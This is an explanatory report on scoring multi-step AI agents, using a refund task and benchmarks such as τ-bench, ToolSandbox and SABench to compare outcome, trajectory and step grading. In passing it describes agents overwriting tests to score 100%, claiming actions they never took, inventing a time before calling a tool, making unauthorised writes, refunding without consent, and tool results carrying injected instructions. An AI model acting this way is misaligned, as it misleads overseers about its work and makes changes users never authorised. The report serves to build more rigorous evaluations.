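# Evaluating multi-step AI agents: whole-trajectory scoring, final-step scoring and mocked intermediate actions

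## What an agent run consists of and which parts can be scored

An AI agent is a language model that calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next action in a loop until the task ends or the model stops early. The tools may search a database, edit a file, click on a web page or send a message. Companies and researchers test agents on whole tasks, such as rebooking a flight or fixing a bug in a program, and a single attempt can take hundreds of actions.

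Unlike a plain question-and-answer test, which gives one answer to grade, an agent run produces a sequence of actions, each taken in circumstances that the earlier ones helped to create. The test designer therefore has to choose which part of the sequence to grade. The designer also has to choose whether the earlier actions are really carried out or are replaced by a recording or some kind of fake. People often confuse these two choices.

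### The loop and its notation

The environment is everything the agent's actions can read or change, including files, databases, websites and the people it deals with. The environment's condition at step t is the state, sₜ. The agent receives an observation, oₜ, which rarely shows the whole state. For example, a screenshot shows only the application in the foreground, while the state includes every process running on the machine (Sager, Meyer et al., 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*). The agent responds with an action, aₜ, which is either a tool call with its arguments or a message to the user.

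Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Δτ-Bench*, a benchmark in which the available tools change from one version to the next, write the loop in two lines:

aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ)

(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ, u)

The sign ~ means "drawn from". In the first line, π is the policy, which assigns a probability to each next action given the history hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). The second line is the transition. It takes the current state, the action and the user's intent u, which the agent cannot see directly, and yields the next state and observation. Most of the trouble with mocked steps arises because the agent chooses actions based on the history, while the environment's response depends on the state.

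State transitions can be fixed or random. *τ-bench*, a customer-service benchmark by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), has both kinds. Each database tool is a Python function that gives the same result whenever it starts from the same state, but a language model plays the customer, and its replies vary from run to run. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) accordingly splits the benchmark's hidden state into a database part and a user part. The user part holds the customer's identity, the preferences revealed so far and the progress of the conversation. In the successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (2025), the customer also has tools and can change the state. The agent can affect the customer's handset, for instance by enabling roaming on the phone company's side so that the handset can roam.

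A trajectory, τ, is the ordered record of every action, tool result and message in one run, plus states where they are stored. (The τ in the benchmark names is unrelated; it stands for "tool-agent-user".) Qiao and colleagues write a trajectory as alternating observations and actions, whereas *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) pairs each action with a state. A grader needs stored states to check what changed, because observations alone only show what the agent saw.

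Some of the terms used here come from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial is one attempt at a task, and a grader is the logic that scores some aspect of the attempt. A grader may be ordinary code, a person, or a judge, which is a language model that grades a trajectory or an answer. According to the same guide, a test of an agent always tests both the model and the software around it that passes tool calls back and forth.

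### A refund in six actions

Suppose a customer of an online shop asks for a $40 refund on order 118. That request is o₀. In the initial state s₀, the shop's database lists the order as delivered and contains no refund for it. A correct run could go like this:

| t | Action aₜ | Observation that follows | Change of state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Look up order 118 | Delivered 12 days ago, one item at $40, card P-7 | None |
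| 1 | Read the return policy | Refunds within 30 days, to the original card, after the customer confirms | None |
| 2 | Ask the customer to confirm $40 to card P-7 | The customer agrees | Consent given |
| 3 | Issue the refund: order 118, $40, card P-7 | Accepted, refund number R-52 | Refund R-52 now exists; the order goes from "delivered" to "refunded" |
| 4 | Look up order 118 again | "Refunded", $40, R-52 | None |
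| 5 | Report the refund and its number to the customer | The run ends | None |

Only one of the six actions changes the shop's records, and the shop cannot easily reverse it, so the agent asks the user to confirm at step 2. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) lists "confirm" among six decisions an agent must get right, alongside act, ask, refuse, stop and recover. It reserves "confirm" for tasks that are feasible but sensitive or irreversible and therefore need the user's explicit sign-off. The retail rules in the benchmark of Yao and colleagues similarly require the user to confirm before an order's status changes to "return requested".

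### Why later actions depend on earlier ones

The agent could not have written the refund call at the start, because it got the card identifier, P-7, from the first lookup. The final message has to contain the number R-52, which did not exist before step 3. Identifiers like these pass from one tool's result into the arguments of the next call.

Steps 0 and 4 make the same call with the same argument but return different results because the refund changed the order record in between. A mock with one prepared reply for that lookup would return "delivered" both times.

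A run also includes the information the agent has gathered. The 30-day limit and the customer's consent determine whether the agent should issue the refund, but neither appears in the refund call.

An earlier action can affect a later one through both the state, because the transition starts from sₜ, and the history, because the policy chooses an action based on hₜ. The effect through the state can stay hidden until something fails. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) simulates a phone on which sending a message raises an error while cellular service is off. Even if the user has asked only to send a text message, the agent has to turn the service on and try again. If the phone is in low-battery mode, the agent must turn that mode off before it can turn on the service.

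Not every sequence is this tightly linked. Sager and colleagues contrast proposing a meeting time, which requires looking up the user's availability first, with filling in the fields of a form, which mostly works in any order. When steps do depend on earlier ones, mistakes carry over. If the agent had opened order 181 at step 0, its question to the customer and its refund call might both look sensible given what it had read, but both would be wrong. Whether to penalise those later steps is a matter of convention. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a collection of agent runs that people labelled step by step, counts every step that depends on an error as wrong until the agent corrects the error or moves on to an unrelated subtask.

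### What to grade

Outcome scoring grades only the final answer or the final state. For the refund, a grader would check that the database has exactly one new refund, of $40 for order 118 to card P-7, and that nothing else has changed. It might also check that the closing message gives the right amount. The answer and the state need separate checks because, as Anthropic notes, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database has no reservation.

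Trajectory-level scoring grades everything that happened during a run. Here the grader would also check whether the agent read the policy and obtained the customer's consent before step 3, whether it issued the refund only once, and whether it looked at the order again afterwards. An agent that skipped step 2 would leave the same refund in the database, so outcome scoring would accept the run. Trajectory-level scoring can catch this corrupt success.

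Step-level scoring grades one action at a time. To test step 3, an evaluator typically gives the agent everything up to the customer's agreement, asks for the next action and compares its tool, order, amount and card with those of the correct action. The part of the run before the action under test is called the prefix, which is h₃ for step 3. The correct action comes from a reference trajectory, a recorded correct run. Reference trajectories also need checking, since a scripted sequence of calls may not work. Qiao and colleagues replay each candidate from its initial state and keep it only if every action succeeds and produces the intended changes.

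Many evaluations combine these. Anthropic outlines graders for a support agent that handles a refund. One checks the state to confirm that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. Another checks the trajectory for three calls: an identity check, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation to the customer. A judge assesses empathy and whether the agent based its response on the policy it had fetched, and another rule limits the conversation to ten turns. Vaghasiya and colleagues prefer separate scores for correct tool use, task completion and verification of the outcome to a single pass or fail.

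### Where the earlier steps come from

In the run above, the agent carried out every action itself and the shop's records changed. Most evaluators would not allow that on a live shop, so they use a sandbox, an isolated environment in which actions are executed and change state. *AgentOrch* (2026) runs its workflows against a local copy of enterprise services, where changes made by one call carry over to later calls, and resets the copy between runs. *ClawsBench* (2026) does something similar for email, calendar, documents, file storage and chat. Before each task it stores a snapshot, a saved state from which a run can restart or branch.

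The earlier steps can also come from a recording of someone or something else's run, so that the agent under test produces only the action being graded. Such a history is called off-policy, as opposed to the on-policy history an agent produces itself. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes this procedure for phone-operating agents. At each step, the model receives a history rebuilt from the reference trajectory and predicts an action, and the evaluation then moves to the next reference step. The observations are typically static screenshots, and the rebuilt history may lack the reasoning the model would have written itself.

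A mock returns a prepared result instead of carrying out an action. A mocked refund tool might return "accepted, R-52" to any call without recording a refund. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test that runs agents in a Linux container with working files, processes and mail services, contrasts itself with benchmarks that use such predefined responses. *ClawsBench* uses the word differently, calling its own services "mock" although they keep full state and the agent's calls change it. In this report's terms, those services are sandboxes.

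A tool simulator is a language model that generates the result of a tool call in place of the real tool. ToolEmu, an early example, uses GPT-4 to simulate 311 tools, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026). *EnvSimBench* (2026) grades the simulator instead of the agent, testing whether a language model can reliably replace an executable environment. A simulated customer is different from a tool simulator. In the benchmark of Yao and colleagues, a language model writes the customer's messages, but real code runs the database.

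Mocks and simulators let the agent choose its earlier actions and fake only the results. A recording replaces both the actions and the results. With any of these methods, including sandboxes, the model may also recognize from the set-up that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

### Two choices, twelve combinations

Surveys already separate the two choices. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) distinguishes what to evaluate from how to evaluate it, and Li and colleagues code the realism of the environment and the level of behaviour assessed as independent properties of a benchmark. The choices are easy to confuse because final-state checks are so often paired with executed runs, and step checks with recordings. Step checks can also be used on executed runs if people or judges label the steps. The labels are needed because, as Sager and colleagues note, the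 reward from a controlled environment, a simulated one that can always be reset, does not indicate which individual actions were right. They conclude that step-level metrics exist only for recorded datasets, but Fan and colleagues had annotators mark each step of executed runs as +1 for progress, 0 for neutral or exploratory, or −1 for wrong or harmful. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a judge decides for every step which subgoal it serves and whether it makes progress.

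The table gives one typical evaluation for each combination. Where it names no benchmark, the example is the refund task. InjecAgent, in the mock row, is a safety test in which tool results contain malicious instructions.

| Earlier steps | Grade the end | Grade the whole trajectory | Grade each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed by the agent | Yao and colleagues: compare the final database with the expected one | Lu and colleagues: check for events that must or must not occur | Fan and colleagues: label every action +1, 0 or −1 |
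| Recording | Supply steps 0 to 4 of the refund; check the closing report | Sager and colleagues: pass the task only if every predicted action matches | Sager and colleagues: count the share of predicted actions that match |
| Mock | The refund tool always returns "accepted"; check the closing report | Prepared results for every call; check which calls the agent made, and in what order | InjecAgent: check whether the agent calls the attacker's tool |
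| Tool simulator | A model invents the order and the receipt; check the closing report | ToolEmu: a judge looks for unsafe behaviour in the run | A judge grades each call the agent makes to the simulated shop |

A score's name seldom shows which cell it belongs in. "Task success" can mean that the agent carried out a run and left the database in the correct final state, or that it predicted every action in someone else's run. Under the second meaning, an agent that read the return policy before looking up order 118 would fail the refund task, even if the customer got the $40.

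## Scoring only the final answer or the final state

An outcome grader may check a reply, code or a changed database. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied 17 popular agent benchmarks and used their findings to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers what to verify before trusting a score. Much of it is about graders that pass bad work or fail good work.

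### Answers, tests and conditions

Answer matching compares the agent's reply with a stored correct answer. If the whole string has to match, "forty dollars" fails when the stored answer is "$40". A looser grader searches the reply for the stored answer, but "the refund was not $40" passes, and so does a reply that lists every possible amount. Some benchmarks use a judge instead. In WebArena, a set of website tasks, one task is to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Logan airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes, but Zhu and colleagues found that the judge accepted a reply of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53.

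Unit tests suit tasks that produce code. In SWE-bench, the agent gets a bug report from a real software project and writes a patch, and the grader runs the project's tests on the patched code. A wrong patch can pass if the tests cover too few cases. Zhu and colleagues describe a bug in seaborn, a Python plotting library, where a curve-fitting function mishandled missing values. In the test data, x and y were missing in the same rows. One agent's patch dropped the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then differed in length. It passed the test but would fail on any data where only one column has gaps. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the human-screened version of the benchmark "flawed".

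Agents can also tamper with tests they can access. SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but anyone could overwrite the files without the password. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could replace the tests with a trivial test and score 100%.

State predicates are conditions on the final state, such as "order 118 has the status 'refunded'". *τ²-Bench* uses them for its telecom tasks. It builds each task from small problems, each of which comes with functions that cause it (turn airplane mode on), functions that solve it (turn airplane mode off) and assertions about the result (the phone has service). Its designers confirmed that the assertions hold once every solution function has run and not before, so an agent that does nothing fails.

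The designer of a predicate has to foresee what might go wrong. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the official graders of six benchmarks by giving them deliberately wrong work. One grader in the benchmark Agents' Last Exam compared five totals from a set of processed transactions, and gave full marks even when every transaction had gone to "unknown customer". *Screen2Bench* (2026), a method for turning screen recordings into computer-use tasks, includes a similar test. With Claude Opus 5.5, 40 of the 46 tasks from a baseline method did not work. In 32 of those 40, the state checks accepted a wrong execution, such as one with a missing step or a wrong value in a field.

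Checks for the intended result also miss unintended changes elsewhere. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) counts the database rows that a run writes in AppWorld, a benchmark built on simulated apps, and compares the count with that of a correct run. This exposes an action that the agent carried out twice. *Agent-Diff* (2026) goes further and grades the difference between the states before and after a run.

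### How τ-bench compares databases

The benchmark of Yao and colleagues compares the entire final database with an expected one, so a run fails if the agent makes an unwanted change to any record. The task designer writes only a reference sequence of calls, which the grader replays from the initial state to produce the expected database. For the refund task, replaying step 3 on s₀ gives a database in which refund R-52 exists and order 118 has the status "refunded". The grader then compares the hash of this database, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the hash of the agent's final database.

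Some tasks also list information the agent must give the customer, and the grader searches the agent's messages for that text. The successor benchmark adds state predicates, a check for expected calls, and statements about the conversation for a judge to assess. Each task specifies which checks count, and a run must pass all of those. In practice, the state of the database determines most results. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Matter of TASTE* that most tasks leave the checks on calls and messages out of the main score, and Zhang and colleagues found no airline or banking task that counts the judge's assessment.

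Other implementations can score the tasks differently. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a version of the benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, uses a judge for the airline tasks and requires both the right tool calls and the right end state for the telecom tasks. GPT-5 scored 58.0% on airline tasks in this version and 62.5% on the benchmark's own leaderboard. With a standard error of 7.1 points, that gap could easily be chance.

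### Credit for any valid route

The main advantage of outcome scoring is that the designer has to specify only the correct outcome. An agent that reads the return policy before looking up order 118, or looks up the order twice, leaves the database in the same state as the reference run and passes. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 146 airline and banking tasks by adding harmless steps to the reference runs, such as an extra read-only call. The grader accepted every variant.

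Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, found a similar pattern in real runs. They counted how far each run departed from the reference in its numbers of state-changing and read-only actions. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each mismatch in state-changing actions cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for a read-only action. They conclude that agents fail mainly at the steps that change something. Part of the gap between the two figures is due to the scoring method, though, because reading a record cannot alter the final database.

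Final-state scoring lets the agent take any sequence of steps but usually accepts only one final state. Cuadron and colleagues point to retail tasks in which the customer wants to "pay with the credit card" but has several cards on file. An agent that picks a reasonable card can still fail because its final database doesn't match the expected one. Final-state scoring also gives credit to corrupt successes, such as the refund without consent.

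### Repeated trials: pass@k and pass^k

An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so evaluators often run each task several times. They then report either pass@k, the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, or pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. Pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for customer service, where the agent needs to succeed with every customer.

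If an agent succeeds in c of n trials on a task, the estimators are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. Of all possible groups of k trials from the n that the evaluator ran, pass@k is the share with at least one success, and pass^k is the share with no failures.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 trials and k = 4. There are C(8, 4) = 70 groups of four trials. Only two trials failed, so every group contains a success and pass@4 = 1. Of the 70 groups, C(6, 4) = 15 contain only successes, so pass^4 = 15/70, or about 0.21. For k = 1, both measures equal the success rate, 0.75.

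Estimating pass^4 as 0.75⁴, about 0.32, gives too high a value on average. The pass@4 of 1 is also only an estimate, because an agent with a true success rate of 75% would fail four times in a row with a probability of 1 in 256.

Averaging pass@k and pass^k over a benchmark's tasks distinguishes agents with the same success rate. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others has a pass@4 and a pass^4 of 0.5, while an agent that solves each task half of the time has a pass@4 of about 0.94 and a pass^4 of about 0.06. GPT-4o solved about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single trial, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

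### An audit of 496 verdicts

More trials do not help if the grader is wrong. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, points out that a benchmark with a single fixed scoring rule has no second rater, so nobody can calculate how reliable its grading is. In a study by Vaghasiya and colleagues, three experts reviewed the records of runs on 496 tasks and judged whether the agent had achieved what the user wanted. They disagreed with the official verdict on 92 tasks, or 18.5%.

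| Benchmark | What the grader examines | Tasks | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 (Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard) | Function calls and the state of a simulator | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | The database and the agent's messages | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | The answer, which a judge compares with reference claims | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| LiveMCPBench | The trajectory and the answer, which a judge reads | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

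The two MCP benchmarks provide tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. LiveMCPBench also gives its judge the trajectory, so the overall rate is not based on the outcome alone.

Vaghasiya and colleagues report the direction of the errors only for τ²-Bench, where eight were false failures and three were false passes. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that official graders err mostly by being too lenient. The two results are compatible, because Zhang and colleagues built wrong solutions to test whether the graders would pass them, while Vaghasiya and colleagues looked at what one capable model did.

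The next table gives an example of each type of error. The audit has no worked examples of trajectory lock-in, imagined completion or answer-only scoring, so those three rows use the refund task.

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Brittle state matching | BFCL v4 fails a run over punctuation, or over fields that have nothing to do with the request |
| Trajectory lock-in | A grader that insists on the reference order of calls fails an agent that reads the policy first |
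| Wrong reference answer, enforced by a text search | The grader looks for "1628" when the correct total is $708 |
| Scoring that omits the request | A customer wants to return two orders; the agent transfers the customer to a person without returning anything, and passes |
| Shifting criteria | LiveMCPBench generates new grading criteria for a task at each evaluation |
| Judge variance | LiveMCPBench's judge can pass a borderline run once and fail it the next time |
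| Imagined completion | A judge gives credit for a refund that the agent announced but never issued |
| Answer-only scoring | The right amount in the closing message earns a pass, whatever the agent did with its tools |
| Departure from the published method | LiveMCPBench's default judge is GPT-4.1 mini, weaker than the judge its paper recommends |

In the $1,628 case, the customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked for the total cost of the other upcoming flights. Two remained, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. The expected answer of $1,628 included the reservations that the customer was cancelling. The agent made all five expected calls and left the database in the correct state, but it failed because its reply did not contain "1628".

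That case is convincing, although Vaghasiya and colleagues label it as retail when it concerns an airline. The overall figure of 18.5% is less convincing. It depends heavily on BFCL, which supplied 200 of the tasks, and they tested only one model on each benchmark. The review took 89 hours, or about 10.8 minutes per task. If all three experts read every run, each spent less than four minutes per run on average.

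Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same set-up. The score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If each of the 95 tasks had an independent 69.4% chance of success, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points. Scores would vary much less if most tasks reliably passed or failed.

Some of this variation comes from the agent, which also started afresh each time. To measure the judge's variation alone, an evaluator has to grade the same material twice. Zhang and colleagues did this for MCP-Atlas, using the setting that should make the judge's output least random. The judge's verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks.

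Vaghasiya and colleagues have a competing benchmark, Tool-Veritas (unrelated to the work of Zhang and colleagues). It first checks the state with fixed rules, and uses a judge only for qualities such as clear communication. The judge cannot overturn a failed state check. Across 70 tasks and six models, its verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 cases (95.5%). In the other 19, it failed runs that the experts had passed. Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a controlled comparison with the other benchmarks, because the tasks and models differ from those in the audit.

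### Agents that pass by doing nothing

The customer with two returns got no help, yet the run passed because the database had not changed. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks on τ-bench. A GPT-4o agent passed about 35% of the airline tasks.

These points come from requests that the agent ought to refuse. For example, a customer asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable and decline, so the database should end up unchanged. If the task requires no particular information in the reply, an agent that never looked up the booking passes too. Its pass^k is 38% for every k because it does the same thing each time, whereas a real agent's score falls as k grows. Another trivial agent, which sends the customer the entire database,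 also satisfies some of the text searches and scores 40% on airline and 9.6% on retail.

Since then, several groups have repaired the benchmark. Cuadron and colleagues, at Amazon, published a corrected version of the airline and retail tasks. In one original retail task, the reference exchanged an item for the identical item, which the shop's policy forbids. In one original airline task, the reference issued a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the reservation. Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* drops 24 of the 50 airline tasks, for reasons such as wrong passenger details and travel dates in the past. In March 2026 Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, released τ³-Bench with many of Amazon's corrections and others from outside contributors, including Anthropic. It has more than 75 task fixes, according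 to EvalScope's *tau3 bench* documentation.

These repairs dealt mainly with wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions, and an agent that does nothing can still pass some tasks. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that an empty run passes the database comparison on 24 airline tasks and gets full marks on 23 of them. Zhu and colleagues' earlier figure of 38% corresponds to 19 of the original 50 tasks. Zhang and colleagues' audit includes the banking tasks added with τ³-Bench, so it probably used the repaired airline tasks too.

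Correcting a reference answer can even make it possible for an agent to pass by doing nothing. After Cuadron and colleagues removed the improper $150 certificate, the reference for that task consisted of a single lookup, which does not change the database.

On another 33 of the 146 tasks, the grader rejects an empty run but accepts at least one near miss, such as a run with a required step left out. It rejects about 53% of the near misses on those tasks. A missing step can go unnoticed if, for example, later actions undo or overwrite its effect. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) counts nine tasks, out of 206 that involve writing to a database, in which a correct run changes the database but ends with it back in its original state.

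Benchmarks avoid the idle-agent problem more easily when every task requires the agent to produce something. Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a command line, and its scientific offshoot TB-Science run tests on the files an agent leaves behind. An empty run failed all 72 tasks that Zhang and colleagues could check there. These benchmarks also need repairs. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of 89 tasks, and version 4.0 fixed 19 more. Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to show whether a change requires new runs, only regrading of stored runs, or neither.

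Zhu and colleagues recommend that every benchmark report the score of a trivial agent, so that readers can at least see how many points an agent can earn without doing the task. A grader needs evidence beyond the database to avoid awarding those points. When the right outcome is a refusal, only the agent's messages and lookups can show whether it checked the fare rules and declined or never started the task.

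## Scoring the whole trajectory

The trajectory includes the messages and lookups that outcome scoring leaves out, but the designer still has to decide which of them matter. Some graders require the agent to repeat a recorded run. Others accept any run that meets certain conditions, such as asking the customer before issuing a refund.

### Matching a reference sequence

The strictest method compares the agent's tool calls with those in a reference trajectory. Exact matching requires the same calls in the same order, with nothing added. In-order matching allows extra calls as long as all the reference calls appear in the right order. Any-order matching only requires all the reference calls to appear, in any order.

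The reference for the refund task has four tool calls: look up order 118, read the return policy, issue the refund and look up the order again. The table shows how each rule would grade five other runs.

| What the agent did differently | Exact | In order | Any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the policy before looking up the order | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Also looked up the customer's profile | Fail | Pass | Pass |
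| Skipped the final lookup | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Issued the refund twice | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Never asked the customer to confirm | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Looser matching accepts more of the harmless variations, but it also accepts the double refund. All three rules accept the run without consent, because they compare only tool calls and an agent would ask for consent in a message. A designer could add that message to the reference, but text matching would not be enough because an agent can ask in many different words. Matching also doesn't show where a run first went wrong, as Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues point out in *Prefix Executability* (2026).

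### Required and forbidden events

For their simulated phone, Lu and colleagues replaced the script with a set of required events, which they call milestones, and forbidden events, which they call minefields. When the user wants to send a text message and cellular service is off, there are four milestones:

1. The settings show that cellular service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the right arguments.
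3. The agent calls the messaging tool with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a message to the right number with roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

The agent can turn on the service and search the contacts in either order. It can also make other calls in between, including failed ones.

The grader compares each milestone with a snapshot of the state after each turn and gives the pair a similarity between 0 and 1. Some fields, such as the phone number, have to match exactly, while the message text only needs to overlap. The grader combines the fields with a geometric mean, so a zero in any field makes the whole similarity zero. It then assigns the milestones to turns in the way that gives the highest average similarity without breaking the required order:

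score₊ = max over f of (1/m) Σᵢ sim(vᵢ, f(vᵢ))

Here m is the number of milestones, vᵢ is a milestone and f(vᵢ) is the turn assigned to it. The grader calculates score₋ for the minefields in the same way. The final score is:

score = score₊ × 1[score₋ = 0]

The last factor is 1 if the agent hit no minefield and 0 otherwise, so an agent that hits a minefield scores 0 whatever else it did. An agent that turns on the service and finds the contact but then runs out of turns scores 2/4 = 0.5.

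Most minefields are in tasks that the agent cannot complete. In one, the agent cannot find out the current time, so it should not call the tool that calculates the difference between two times. GPT-4 made up a time, called the tool and scored zero. Like the refusals in τ-bench, these tasks favour agents that do little. Mistral-7B averaged 76.8 out of 100 on them and 29.8 overall, while GPT-4o averaged 42.0 on them and 73.0 overall. Lu and colleagues describe the weak models' high scores as a side effect rather than a sign of ability.

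In the refund example, a designer could require the agent to read the policy before refunding and could make a second refund a minefield. A milestone can also use the output of an earlier tool call, so the grader could check that the card in the refund call is the one from the order lookup. Consent is harder to check, and Lu and colleagues list mandatory confirmation among the things their benchmark does not cover.

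Milestones also take a lot of work to write. Two specialists created the benchmark's 1,032 scenarios; one wrote them and the other checked them by attempting the tasks. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing. A language model drafts several plans for a task, and code discards any plan that uses a missing tool or contains a circular ordering. The final graph keeps the milestones and ordering rules that appear in most of the remaining plans. As a result, the graph can require a sequence that is only a habit of the model. If most plans looked up order 118 before reading the policy, the graph would require the agent to do the same.

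Shi and colleagues report that four models' scores are further apart under their evaluator than under a judge that reads the whole run at once. A wider spread is useful only if the evaluator ranks the models correctly, and we can't tell whether it does from the spread alone.

### Prefix executability

An agent can reach every milestone after a string of failed calls. Rezaeian and colleagues measure those failures. They call a tool call executable if the tool is available, the arguments have the right form, the values it refers to exist and the current state permits the call. A prefix, meaning the first k calls of the agent's own run, is executable if every call in it is. Fixed code replays the calls and stops at the first one the environment rejects, so the method needs no judge.

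First-error depth is the position of the first rejected call in a run. If a run has T calls and none is rejected, the depth is T + 1. The trajectory executability rate is the share of runs without a rejected call. The recovery rate is the share of runs with a rejected call that still succeed.

Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, tries to issue a refund without a card identifier, reads the policy, issues the refund correctly and looks up the order again. The shop rejects the second of the five calls, so the first-error depth is 2. The database is correct at the end, so the run counts as a recovery.

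Rezaeian and colleagues tested three models with four agent designs on tasks from three benchmarks, for a total of 6,768 runs. The most extreme result came from Llama-4 Maverick on 200 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, when the agent followed an unchecked plan. Only 10 runs had no rejected call, and all 10 succeeded. Of the other 190, 138 succeeded (a 73% recovery rate), so all but 10 of the 148 successes came after a rejected call.

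When a language model checked the plan first, the share of fully executable runs rose from 5% to 88%, while the success rate rose only from 74% to 79%. Outcome scoring would have missed most of that improvement. But checking the plan did not consistently help on the airline and retail tasks of τ³-Bench. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that new information from the customer may make advance plans outdated.

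A rejected call is not necessarily a serious mistake. The failed refund in the example changed nothing, and the agent is expected to learn from errors in some tasks on the simulated phone. An agent can also do something wrong even when every call succeeds, such as issuing a refund without consent through a tool that does not check for it.

### Side-effect checks

Another approach is to list the changes that the user has authorised and look for any others. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks that works this way. For each run, code extracts the set W of successful writes, recording which tool made each one, which object it changed and which fields it affected. The code then removes the set A of authorised writes:

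unauthorised writes = W ∖ A

A also contains a few bookkeeping changes. A separate check replays all the writes from the initial state and tests whether the agent reached the goal.

In one type of task, the user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and there is a linked internal ticket. An agent that replies and also comments on the ticket has reached the goal but made an unauthorised write. Comparing the full final databases would usually catch the extra comment too, but the agent would get the same failing result as if it had never replied. SABench also catches extra changes that a later action undoes, because it checks the writes in the trajectory.

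Eleven models attempted every task once. They reached the goal in 89.2% of runs and made at least one unauthorised write in 15.2%. Of the runs that reached the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised write.

That last figure depends heavily on 45 tasks that are deliberately ambiguous. For example, the user asks the agent to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when two emails match. The agent should ask which one, so any write counts as unauthorised. These tasks have no goal condition, so every run on them counts as reaching the goal. They account for about three quarters of the successful runs with unauthorised writes. On the other 156 tasks, the rate is 4.1% (95% confidence interval 2.2% to 6.4%).

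The differences between models are large in either case. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 reached the goal at almost the same rate (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek made unauthorised writes in 23.9% of all runs, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5.4.

For an unambiguous task, the authorised set stays the same throughout the run. If it contains a $40 refund for order 118 to card P-7, that refund counts as authorised whether the agent issues it before or after the customer agrees. To catch a refund issued without consent, the grader has to check when the agent acted as well as what it changed.

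### Gating success on the procedure

Once a grader has several checks, it needs a rule for combining them. Anthropic describes three options: a weighted total that has to reach a threshold, a binary rule that every check must pass, and a mixture of the two. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the binary rule, which they call gating. A run counts as a success only if it passes the benchmark's own grader and six further checks:

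U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf

U is the benchmark's result, and every term is either 0 or 1. The table describes the six checks and gives an example of failing each one in the refund task.

| Check | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance, I_pc | The agent's actions follow the rules | The agent issues the refund without asking for confirmation |
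| Policy faithfulness, I_pf | Its statements about the rules are true | It says that customers have 60 days to ask for a refund |
| Execution consistency, I_ec | Its claims about its actions match what it did | It announces a refund that it never issued |
| Data faithfulness, I_df | It reports tool results correctly | It gives the refund number as R-25 |
| Intent adherence, I_intent | It respects the customer's stated wishes | It transfers a customer who has refused a transfer |
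| Question fulfilment, I_qf | It answers direct questions or explains why it cannot | It ignores a question about when the money will arrive |

If the agent issues a refund without confirmation, the database is still correct, so U = 1, but the shop's policy requires confirmation, so I_pc = 0. Even if the agent passes the other five checks, U′ = 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0. Averaging the seven terms would give the run 6/7, or about 0.86, and hide the violation.

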